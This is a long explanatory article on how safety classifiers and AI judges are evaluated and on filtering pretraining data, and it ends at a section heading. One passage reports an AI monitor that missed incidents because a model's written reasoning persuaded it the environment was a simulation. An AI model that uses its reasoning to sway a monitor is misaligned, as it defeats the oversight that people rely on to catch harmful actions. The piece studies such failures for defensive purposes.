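The violation rate of a single batch can often be estimated with less labelling. People read all 288 flagged responses and find the 90 violations. They then read a random 2,000 of the 9,712 responses that the classifier passed and find, say, two more. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 10 missed violations in the batch, with a 95% interval from 1 to 35. The violation rate is then between about 0.9% and 1.25%, and people have read 2,288 responses. In the table above, more than twice as much labelling gave a much wider interval.

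This works because the classifier has already put most of the violations into a small group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a more general estimator that similarly starts from the judge's results and uses human labels to correct the remaining error. However, someone has to repeat the reading for every new batch, whereas a developer can reuse a classifier's error rates for as long as they remain accurate.

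#### Comparing two models

Error rates measured on one model's responses may not hold for the next model. Suppose two models each break the policy in 1% of responses, but the second writes in a style that raises the classifier's false positive rate from 2% to 2.5%. The classifier then flags 3.38% of the second model's responses. A developer who corrects both results with the first model's error rates will get 1% for the first model and 1.56% for the second, and will wrongly conclude that the second breaks the policy about 56% more often.

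*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify any calibration set they share between models. It also recommends publishing the judge's *J*, which is recall minus the false positive rate, for each model, along with the difference between models. The correction divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies any error in the numerator. A large difference in *J* between two models is a strong reason not to use the same calibration set for both. The paper also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

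Its other recommendations are easy to follow and would make published scores much more useful. A report should state whether its figures are raw or corrected, name the correction, give the size of the calibration set, and explain which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers. Few of the scores in the previous section include all of this information. This matters because, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built.

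### OpenAI's image classifier, on test data and on real uploads

A classifier's precision can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic, even at the same threshold. A recent example is a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, whose model card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections for offline and online evaluation. Platforms already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method can't detect new ones. The classifier estimates whether a new image is likely to show abuse.

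Few organisations can lawfully hold the images needed for a test. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material, enabled OpenAI to train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A single recall figure would hide that gap, and a correction based on it would understate abuse of Black children.

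ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. It says the card reports weaker results for the youngest children and acknowledges that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. Other suppliers publish nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

For the online evaluation, OpenAI used images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result because the same number of real cases among 52% as many flags means 1.9 times the precision. That is a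 large improvement for the people who have to look at the flagged images. But doubled precision could mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, and comparing the two tools' flags doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools miss.

According to ROOST, the card explains why precision can differ greatly between held-out test data and real traffic. The main reason is the base rate, as in the example that opened this section. The next table uses a hypothetical image classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

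| Share of images that show abuse | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a balanced test set | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Real uploads can also include kinds of innocent images that the test set lacks, which would change the false positive rate too. A platform therefore has to measure precision on its own traffic before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

The early results from OpenAI's partners are hard to compare because each partner measured something different. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That figure measures precision only for the highest scores. SafetyKit's 90% measures recall, and only for drawings and animations. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's banning rules as well as the classifier.

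National statistics have the same weakness as a raw flagged rate. ROOST points out that as more platforms get access to detection tools, reports to child-safety hotlines may rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

### Why classifiers disagree about the same text

Two classifiers run over the same batch often flag very different shares of it, most commonly because they follow different policies. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers against more than 1,000 rules drawn from over 150 published policies, in fields such as finance, law and software. For each rule, language models with little or no safety training wrote texts that broke it, and a model then rewrote those texts into acceptable ones on the same topic. The table gives the recall of six classifiers in five of the areas.

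| Classifier | Social media messages | EU data protection | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% | 88% | 86% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 90% | 77% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 3% | 61% | 29% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 25% | 49% | 8% | 70% |
| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| OpenAI text moderation | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

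The last two products scored zero because their makers designed them to catch things like hate and violence, and a polite request for help with insider trading contains neither. The zeros don't mean the products are broken, but a bank that scores its chatbot with a general moderation tool will get a flagged rate close to zero whatever the chatbot tells its customers.

The table also leaves out the false alarms that can accompany high recall. On the data protection texts, WildGuard had 90% recall but an F1 of 66%, which implies that only about half of its flags were right. Even so, Kang and colleagues found that the classifiers as a group tended to miss violations rather than raise false alarms.

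Upgrading a classifier can change a model's score even when the model has not changed. Between Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4, recall rose from 49% to 61% on finance and fell from 25% to 3% on data protection. A company that switched versions would have seen its recorded privacy violations almost disappear. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the Llama Guard series on social media, with newer versions covering more kinds of risk but sometimes doing worse on the common ones.

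#### Style and language

Accuracy also varied with writing style. IBM's Granite Guardian models did well on finance, education and human resources, where the language is formal, while a judge based on GPT-4o did best on social media. Kang and colleagues suspect that each was trained mostly on the kind of text it handled well. The classifiers were also more reliable on conversations than on single requests, perhaps because a conversation gives more clues to what the user wants. All 19 classifiers did worse on text deliberately altered to evade them.

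The language a policy is written in can also change the scores. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests with scenarios about refugees and asylum seekers, for which Mozilla.ai wrote policies in English and Farsi. The classifiers scored responses differently depending on which version of the same policy they received. They also often passed claims they had no way to check, such as that a charity exists or that a law is still in force.

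Giving the judge a search tool changed few verdicts. When 35 conference participants compared judges with and without tools, 90% of the verdicts agreed. In one case, the judge with tools caught a factual error that the judge without them had missed. Tool use varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, and GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2.

#### Length and reasoning traces

Long texts give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an operator splits each response into passages, checks them separately and flags the response if any passage fails. If the false positive rate is 1% per passage and the errors are independent, an acceptable response has a 1% chance of being flagged if it has one passage, 9.6% if it has 10 and 39% if it has 50. A model that starts writing longer answers would then appear to become less safe.

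Reasoning traces are often long, and they may mention harmful options that the model then rejects. *TRACE* tests how well 18 classifiers handle them, using 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and final response in English and Chinese. Half of the models that wrote the responses were ordinary safety-trained models, and the other half were copies modified to suppress refusals. As a result, 46% of the traces and 45% of the final responses are unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for five of the classifiers.

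| Classifier | Prompts | Final responses | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | 87% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 63% | 51% |

Fourteen of the 18 classifiers did best on prompts and worst on traces. A program that flagged every trace without reading it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 46%, which gives an F1 of 63%. Six of the 18 classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, scored below that on traces. A developer could not have predicted WildGuard's low score on traces from its result on prompts, so a developer who wants to score traces should test the classifier on traces.

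Nearly all the classifiers scored higher in Chinese than in English. Because so many different products show this pattern, it is more likely that the Chinese examples are easier or include more violations, which raises F1, than that the classifiers understand Chinese better. Llama Guard 4 was an exception on prompts, scoring 69% in English and 57% in Chinese.

*TRACE* also had each classifier quote the words that justified its verdict, and compared these with the passages the annotators had picked out. The best classifier's overlap score was below 15% for prompts, traces and responses. Human reviewers who read only the quoted passage would often read the wrong part of the text.

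#### A judge that believes what it reads

Showing a judge a model's reasoning trace can also make it miss behaviour it would otherwise flag. In 2026 Anthropic used an AI monitor to search more than 140,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents, and the monitor missed the behaviour it was meant to detect. *Confidently Incorrect*, a post on a software-testing blog (Klain, 2026), reports that Claude's written reasoning had led the monitor to believe the environment was a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it received the reasoning, and about 50% when it received only the tool calls and their results.

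This is a single case, and a flag does not prove a violation. But a fiftyfold difference on the same actions is far larger than any error considered so far, and a correction formula could repair it only if the calibration set contained similarly persuasive transcripts. The case also complicates the advice to give the judge as much context as possible. A sensible precaution is to score the actions twice, with and without the model's explanation, and have people read the cases where the verdicts differ.

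### When the reference labels come from another model

All these error rates require a trusted set of correct answers, but human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many evaluators use a stronger model's verdicts instead. *TRACE* takes the majority vote of DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5, and sends an example to people only if none of the models in the majority quoted a passage that appears in the text. Its F1 scores therefore measure agreement with those three models. If all three make the same mistake, a classifier that avoids it will get a lower score.

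Anthropic's work on self-assessment has the same difficulty. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words.

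On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own, so it is not the same as recall on real misuse. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of real misuse and has no false positives. Self-assessment would then catch between 62% and 82% of real misuse, depending on how much it found of what the stronger classifier missed.

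Self-assessment probably does find extra cases. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Such a conversation would count as a false positive in a comparison with the stronger classifier, so the true false positive rate may be below 1%. It could also be higher if the two classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless conversations.

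Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most flags can be wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would yield 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, a precision of 7%. The urgency rating helps because it lets reviewers start with the cases where agreement is highest. However, if a user has misled the model into treating a request as innocent, the assessor may make the same mistake, since it is the same model. A similar problem arises when one classifier both filters training data and grades the result.

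*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators, which needs only a modest sample labelled by several people. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that annotator did. Across ten datasets and six models, the models sometimes passed, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions. Those models are now old, but the test works with any model. A developer would need to run it on examples labelled under its own policy, because a model that passes on one labelling task may fail on another.

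### Synthetic test sets

Sometimes real examples are too sensitive to share. When Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, the agency could not hand over classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they used synthetic data. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and some example prompts, and Anthropic used these to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. The agency then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

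In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All the errors were misses, so the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong equals 5.2% of the concerning ones, which means that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. The accuracy figure therefore applies to traffic in which most prompts seek help with a nuclear weapon, but Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare in real use.

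The test found no false positives, but it may have included too few harmless prompts to show that such errors are rare. When a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the set had 300 prompts, around 80 would have been harmless, so the false positive rate could have been nearly 4%. Only a much larger set of harmless conversations could show that the rate was low enough for live traffic.

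The classifier did produce false positives when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news, a case that none of the test prompts covered. Anthropic found that a second step, in which a model summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

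Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well outside the test environment, and offers one piece of evidence about recall. Its own red teamers, who test its models by trying to misuse them, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is a fairer test than using prompts written to check the classifier. But people trying to write alarming prompts probably produce clearer examples than someone hiding a real project, so the result is weak evidence of how many ambiguous cases the classifier misses.

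## How does a guardrail classifier become a filter for pretraining data?

Anthropic's nuclear classifier monitors conversations with a model that has already finished training. A developer can also use a classifier earlier, to filter the documents collected for pretraining. This is broadly the same batch job as scoring stored responses, but web pages differ from chat messages in ways that cause errors in a classifier built for chat, and there are far more of them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight language model whose developers started with 245 billion web pages. Removing exact copies left 97 billion.

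### Long pages and no question

When a classifier checks a chatbot's answer, the user's request helps to show what the answer is for. A web page comes with no request, and the developer can't know who will later ask the model about the subject, or why. The classifier therefore has to determine from the page alone whether it encourages harm or only discusses it, which is difficult because a safety data sheet for bleach and a guide to poisoning someone may name the same chemicals.

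In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective API on 491 web pages that two Microsoft specialists had labelled. Perspective scores short texts, so the researchers split each page into 500-character pieces and took the highest score. Perspective reached 80% precision but only 51% recall. GPT-4o, given detailed instructions about web pages, reached 87% precision and 79% recall.

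Much of the gap arises because Jigsaw trained Perspective mainly to recognise hate, sexual content and bias, while the test pages also included misinformation, crime and self-harm. Splitting a page into pieces also produces more false alarms, as it does with long responses, and a piece that quotes a threat may not include the sentence that condemns the threat.

The instructions have GPT-4o sort pages into three groups instead of two. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the listed harms, "topical" pages discuss them neutrally, and "toxic" pages promote them. A developer can then drop the toxic pages and keep topical ones, such as a clinic's advice on eating disorders. GPT-4o still struggled with news reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them, and its recall on hate and violence was 61%. With the same instructions, recall fell to 55% for Gemini 2 Flash and 3% for a 32-billion-parameter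 version of DeepSeek's R1, so anyone who switches models needs to test the instructions again.

GPT-4o is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that takes up to 1,024 tokens of a page as input. Its F1 was 85%, or 83% when the input was limited to 512 tokens. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with the specialists. HarmFormer also shared GPT-4o's tendency to wrongly flag news reports, which made up most of its false positives.

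*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger scan, in which a small safety classifier rated each document in a 1.15-trillion-token collection from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). It gave 4.7% of the documents a score of 3 or more. Claude Opus 4.6 then rechecked 975 documents with the top score and rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false alarms included domain ownership records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets.

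The ratings came from Claude, not from human labelers, but an address record hardly seems like a borderline case. The recheck covered only documents that scored 3 or more, so it gives no estimate of how much harmful text the classifier missed.

### Paying to score every document

Minder and colleagues report that the whole scan with the small classifier took about 579 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Training their 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion of those tokens took 6,300 GPU-hours. At the same rate, scoring only the text used in training would have taken about 250 GPU-hours, or 4% of the training time.

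Large models need far more compute. The researchers also needed a model to write a short comment on each of 102 million documents, and estimated that this would take 10,800 GPU-hours with gpt-oss-120b and 1.7 million with Kimi K2.5. Writing a comment takes more compute than returning a verdict, but at the gpt-oss-120b rate, Reflection's 97 billion pages would need about 10 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as Reflection used to pretrain Beam on newer chips.

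Developers usually filter pretraining data in stages. Suppose a collection has one billion documents, and filtering each million costs $1 with a keyword list, $10 with a small classifier and $1,000 with a large model.

| Stages | Documents the large model reads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 1 billion | $1,000,000 |
| Keyword list, then large model | 100 million | $101,000 |
| Keyword list, small classifier, then large model | 5 million | $7,000 |

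In the second row, the keyword list approves 90% of the documents and passes the rest to the next stage. In the third, the small classifier approves 95% of what it receives. With two stages, the cost per document is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of each stage and *e* is the share of documents that the first stage passes on. When the second stage costs a thousand times as much as the first, nearly all the savings come from making *e* small.

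The 90% figure is realistic. EleutherAI's filtering study *Deep Ignorance* used a list of blocked terms to approve about that share of documents with very little compute, then passed the rest to a small classifier.

Staging also affects accuracy. Suppose that one document in 1,000 breaks the policy, the keyword list passes 95% of these to the large model, and the large model has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The two stages together catch 85.5% of the violations, rather than 90%, because those the list misses never reach the large model. But they flag only about 1.8 million documents, of which 46% are violations, while the large model alone would flag 10.9 million, of which 8% are violations. The real improvement would be smaller, because harmless documents that contain blocked terms are also the ones the large model is most likely to flag by mistake.

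A first stage therefore needs very high recall, which is hard to verify. Mendu and colleagues used deliberately broad instructions to cut one million pages to about 50,000 before asking people to label any. In an earlier check, those instructions had caught all of roughly 200 relevant pages. Even so, they could still miss 1.5% of relevant pages in general, and the researchers had found the test pages by searching for the topics in question, which probably made them easier to recognise.

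Many developers stop after a simple first stage. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on basic rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from listed addresses or pages with explicit profanity. C4 and FineWeb, two widely used public datasets, were both filtered using sexual and hateful keywords. GPT-4o labelled 2.1% of pages in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb as toxic, compared with 4.1% in Common Crawl, the raw web archive. These rates are not corrected for labelling errors, but they suggest that keyword filters miss a good deal of toxic text.

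### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a filter at every stage from the choice of classifier to the finished model. They wanted to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of Anthropic's models, and they compared five kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | How it decides | Cost |
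|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Counts how densely a document mentions names on a list of sensitive terms | Lowest |
| FastText | Weighs words and word pairs, using labelled examples | Very low |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the policy and the document | High |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |

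The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the model without safety training wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The researchers scored all the classifiers except name matching by F1, which combines precision and recall. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

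Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the entire pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier, which uses a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also tried running name matching alongside this classifier and using the prompted classifier as a second step.

They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Removing documents would normally leave the second model with less training data, which could lower its scores for reasons unrelated to weapons, so the team drew the filtered set from a larger pool to give both models the same number of documents.

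#### How a fall of 2.9 points becomes 33%

At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get 25% by guessing. Chen and colleagues measure the fall against the part of the score above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%.

The number of correct answers fell by about 9%. Subtracting the guessing rate makes sense, but readers can easily misread the result as a one-third drop in correct answers.

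If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 33.7% means it knew about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means it knew about 8%. The unfiltered model therefore had little weapons knowledge for filtering to remove. It was medium-sized by Anthropic's standards, so the experiment can't show how much a far larger model would learn from the documents that the filter missed.

Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the relative reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. The fall in accuracy is clearly larger than chance would explain.

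At that threshold, the team found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, with some thresholds appearing to help and others to hurt. Chemistry and biology suffered most when the filter was too aggressive, as expected given how close they are to the material removed.

#### Why the best classifier made the filter worse

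Adding name matching made no consistent difference, probably because the fine-tuned classifier already flagged most of the same documents. Adding the prompted classifier, which had the best F1, made the filter ineffective, and the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. An answer to an exam question is short and on topic, whereas a web page may have a relevant paragraph hidden among advertisements and comments. They also suspect that harm in this area is too subtle to describe fully in written instructions, which gives an advantage to a classifier that learns from labelled examples. Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully accounts for the result. One would expect a second step that clears some of the flagged documents to weaken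 a filter, but not to leave the model with more knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. Some of the increase may be due to chance.

Reflection's work on quality classifiers, which separate well-written and informative pages from junk, supports the first explanation. The company compared four classifiers on labelled documents, including a sample of real web pages, and then trained models on the data each one selected. The classifiers ranked in the same order in both tests. Judging quality is a different task from finding weapons information, but the result suggests that a quick test on labelled documents can predict how well a filter works if the documents are the kind the filter will process. Training a few small models on the filtered data is a safer test.

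### Filtering single tokens

A history of a war may contain two paragraphs on field surgery. If a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, deleting the whole book is wasteful, but keeping it lets the model learn from those paragraphs. Stray passages can have a surprisingly large effect. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

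Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring field, biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared two token-filtering methods against ordinary document filtering.

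Pretraining adjusts the model according to how wrong its prediction of each token was. The first method, loss masking, skips that adjustment for flagged tokens. They stay in the text as context, so the passage remains coherent, but the model isn't trained to produce them. The second method, removal, skips the adjustment and also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. This makes the text less coherent but prevents the model from learning anything from the flagged tokens.

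#### Building the token classifier

Labelling individual tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They had Claude models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

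This process took too much compute to run on the whole collection, so they used it to train a small classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because whether "virus" is a medical word may depend on what comes after it. It reached an F1 of 89% on web pages, compared with 81% for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Their document classifier reached 94%, but labelling a whole document is easier.

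#### Results

The first comparison used 521-million-parameter models and thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the methods reduced performance on medical text equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less.

The advantage grew with model size. After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These ratios exaggerate the difference in prediction, because even a modest improvement takes much more computing power. Predicting text is also the skill that token filtering suppresses, so this measure may make the method look more effective than it is.

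Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on other subjects stayed about the same, except for a slight drop in biology after token filtering. When the models had to answer common health questions in their own words, the token-filtered ones were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one response described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

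They also measured how much further training on medical text would restore the lost ability. Token removal was the hardest to undo. Restoring the ability took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It took three times as much as RMU after loss masking and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

To test whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about, the researchers trained the models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would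 be enough to refuse a whole subject but not to make finer distinctions, and the filtered models were indeed poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

#### Mistakes in the labels

Deliberately flipping some of the classifier's labels sharply weakened the filter, and the first few errors did the most harm. Lowering the threshold helped, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and still leaves plenty of other text. But the lower threshold also made the models worse overall, so a developer would need more computing power to compensate.

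Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out tokens than those trained on token labels. This makes the method easier to apply to subjects where no suitable autoencoder exists.

The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a much larger one might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents supplied with a question. Medicine is also a broad subject with its own vocabulary, and a narrow set of weapons-related facts may be harder to separate from ordinary science. Rathi and Radford recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

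### Other things to do with flagged text

Deletion and token filtering try to keep the model from learning certain content, while other approaches let it learn from flagged text in a controlled way.

| Treatment | What the model learns from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing in it | Useful text in the same document disappears too |
| Mask or replace tokens | The rest of the document | The developer needs a token classifier |
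| Rewrite the document | A safer version | A language model has to rewrite every flagged document |
| Add a label | The full text and its label | The knowledge stays in the model |
| Add a comment | The full text and a response to it | The knowledge stays, and the comments cost money to write |
| Confine it to removable parameters | The full text, until the developer erases those parameters | Training takes more computing power |

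Rewriting aims to change how a document presents its information while keeping as much of that information as possible. It is better suited to a hateful account of a real event than to instructions for making a weapon, because the information in the instructions is itself harmful.

The developer labels each document by putting a marker of its quality in front of it. The model learns to associate each marker with text of that quality, so the developer can later use the marker for good text to steer the finished model. Chen and colleagues object that the model still learns the harmful knowledge, which a determined user might extract.

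Minder and colleagues had a language model write a short first-person comment on each flagged document, rather than just labeling it. Each comment reflected on the document's content in light of 35 written principles. The researchers inserted the comments, which averaged 53 tokens, at random points in the text. They also added comments to an equal amount of unflagged text, so that the model being trained would not associate the commenting voice only with harmful material. Models trained this way resisted attempts to bypass their safety training better than a model that learned nothing from the flagged documents.

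False positives do little harm with this approach. If the classifier wrongly flags an address record, the model reads an unnecessary comment but loses no information. Minder and colleagues could therefore use such an imprecise classifier and choose a low threshold. However, writing the 51.4 million comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as training the model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) proposes the last option in the table, Selective Gradient Masking. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters. Flagged text can change only those parameters. Text that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence trains the rest of the model while the reserved parameters are switched off, and text with an uncertain label trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which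 removes most of what the model learned from the flagged text.

Selective Gradient Masking's main advantage is that it tolerates missed violations. In one experiment, the researchers tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. Ordinary filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Selective Gradient Masking lost effectiveness more slowly as more stories went unlabelled, because those stories still mostly changed the reserved part of the model. It also made the model somewhat worse at English.

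In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Their method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than deleting the biology articles, with or without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles. The method took about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. No result yet shows that it works in a model hundreds of times larger.

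The right threshold depends on what the developer does with flagged documents. If they are deleted, every false positive removes harmless text from the training data. Shilov and colleagues give the example of the classifier from EleutherAI's study, which had 98% recall but only 44% precision and would remove more than 8% of the training data. A developer who instead adds comments to flagged documents, or trains removable parameters on them, can flag more.

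### What developers disclose

Companies that train the leading models rarely describe their safety filters in detail. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who calls the companies "incredibly secretive" and attributes their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

OpenAI's documents show that it filters training data in several ways, including with a guardrail classifier. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes a first stage that excludes whole websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. This takes less computation than even a keyword list because it skips processing the pages. According to the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI also uses its Moderation API, the same kind of check that other companies run on live chat, together with other safety classifiers to keep out harmful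 or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors. For its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI also reused the weapons-related filters it had built for GPT-4o.

The later cards are no more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* mentions safety classifiers only in general terms and doesn't name the Moderation API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions which policy OpenAI applied, how much text it removed or how often the classifiers were wrong. Anthropic has published more about its method, but Chen and colleagues describe an experiment and don't say whether any released Claude model used the filter.

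The imbalance is clearest in Reflection's report on Beam, because Reflection is so open about everything else. The report tracks the company's English web text through each stage of quality filtering. Removing near-duplicates cut it from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion, simple rules cut that to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. Reflection also explains that it wrote separate rules for each subject because the standard ones would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematics, code and science pages it kept.

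Reflection describes its safety filtering in a single paragraph. It says that it removed duplicates to limit memorisation, filtered out content that is "not safe for work", and removed or redacted personal data, but it gives no thresholds, error rates or volumes for these steps. It also says that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which implies that Beam's filtering did not.

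A filter aimed at sexual content and personal data probably wouldn't reduce a model's knowledge of biology, and Beam has a lot of it. Beam scored 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21% for human experts, and tied for third among the 13 open models that Reflection compared. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the score doesn't show that Beam could help anyone build a weapon. Reflection relies mainly on later training to make the model refuse requests for that kind of help.

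## Does removing flagged text make a model safer?

A developer may remove flagged text to keep a model from learning something, such as laboratory methods that would help someone build a biological weapon, or to keep it from behaving badly, such as by writing abuse or helping with fraud. These aims are separate, because a model that knew no virology might agree to every request and still be little help to someone trying to build such a weapon.

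Filtering training data works fairly well for limiting what a model knows, at least in the small models that researchers have tested publicly. The results are mixed for changing how a model behaves, and deletion alone sometimes seems to do harm.

### Keeping a model ignorant

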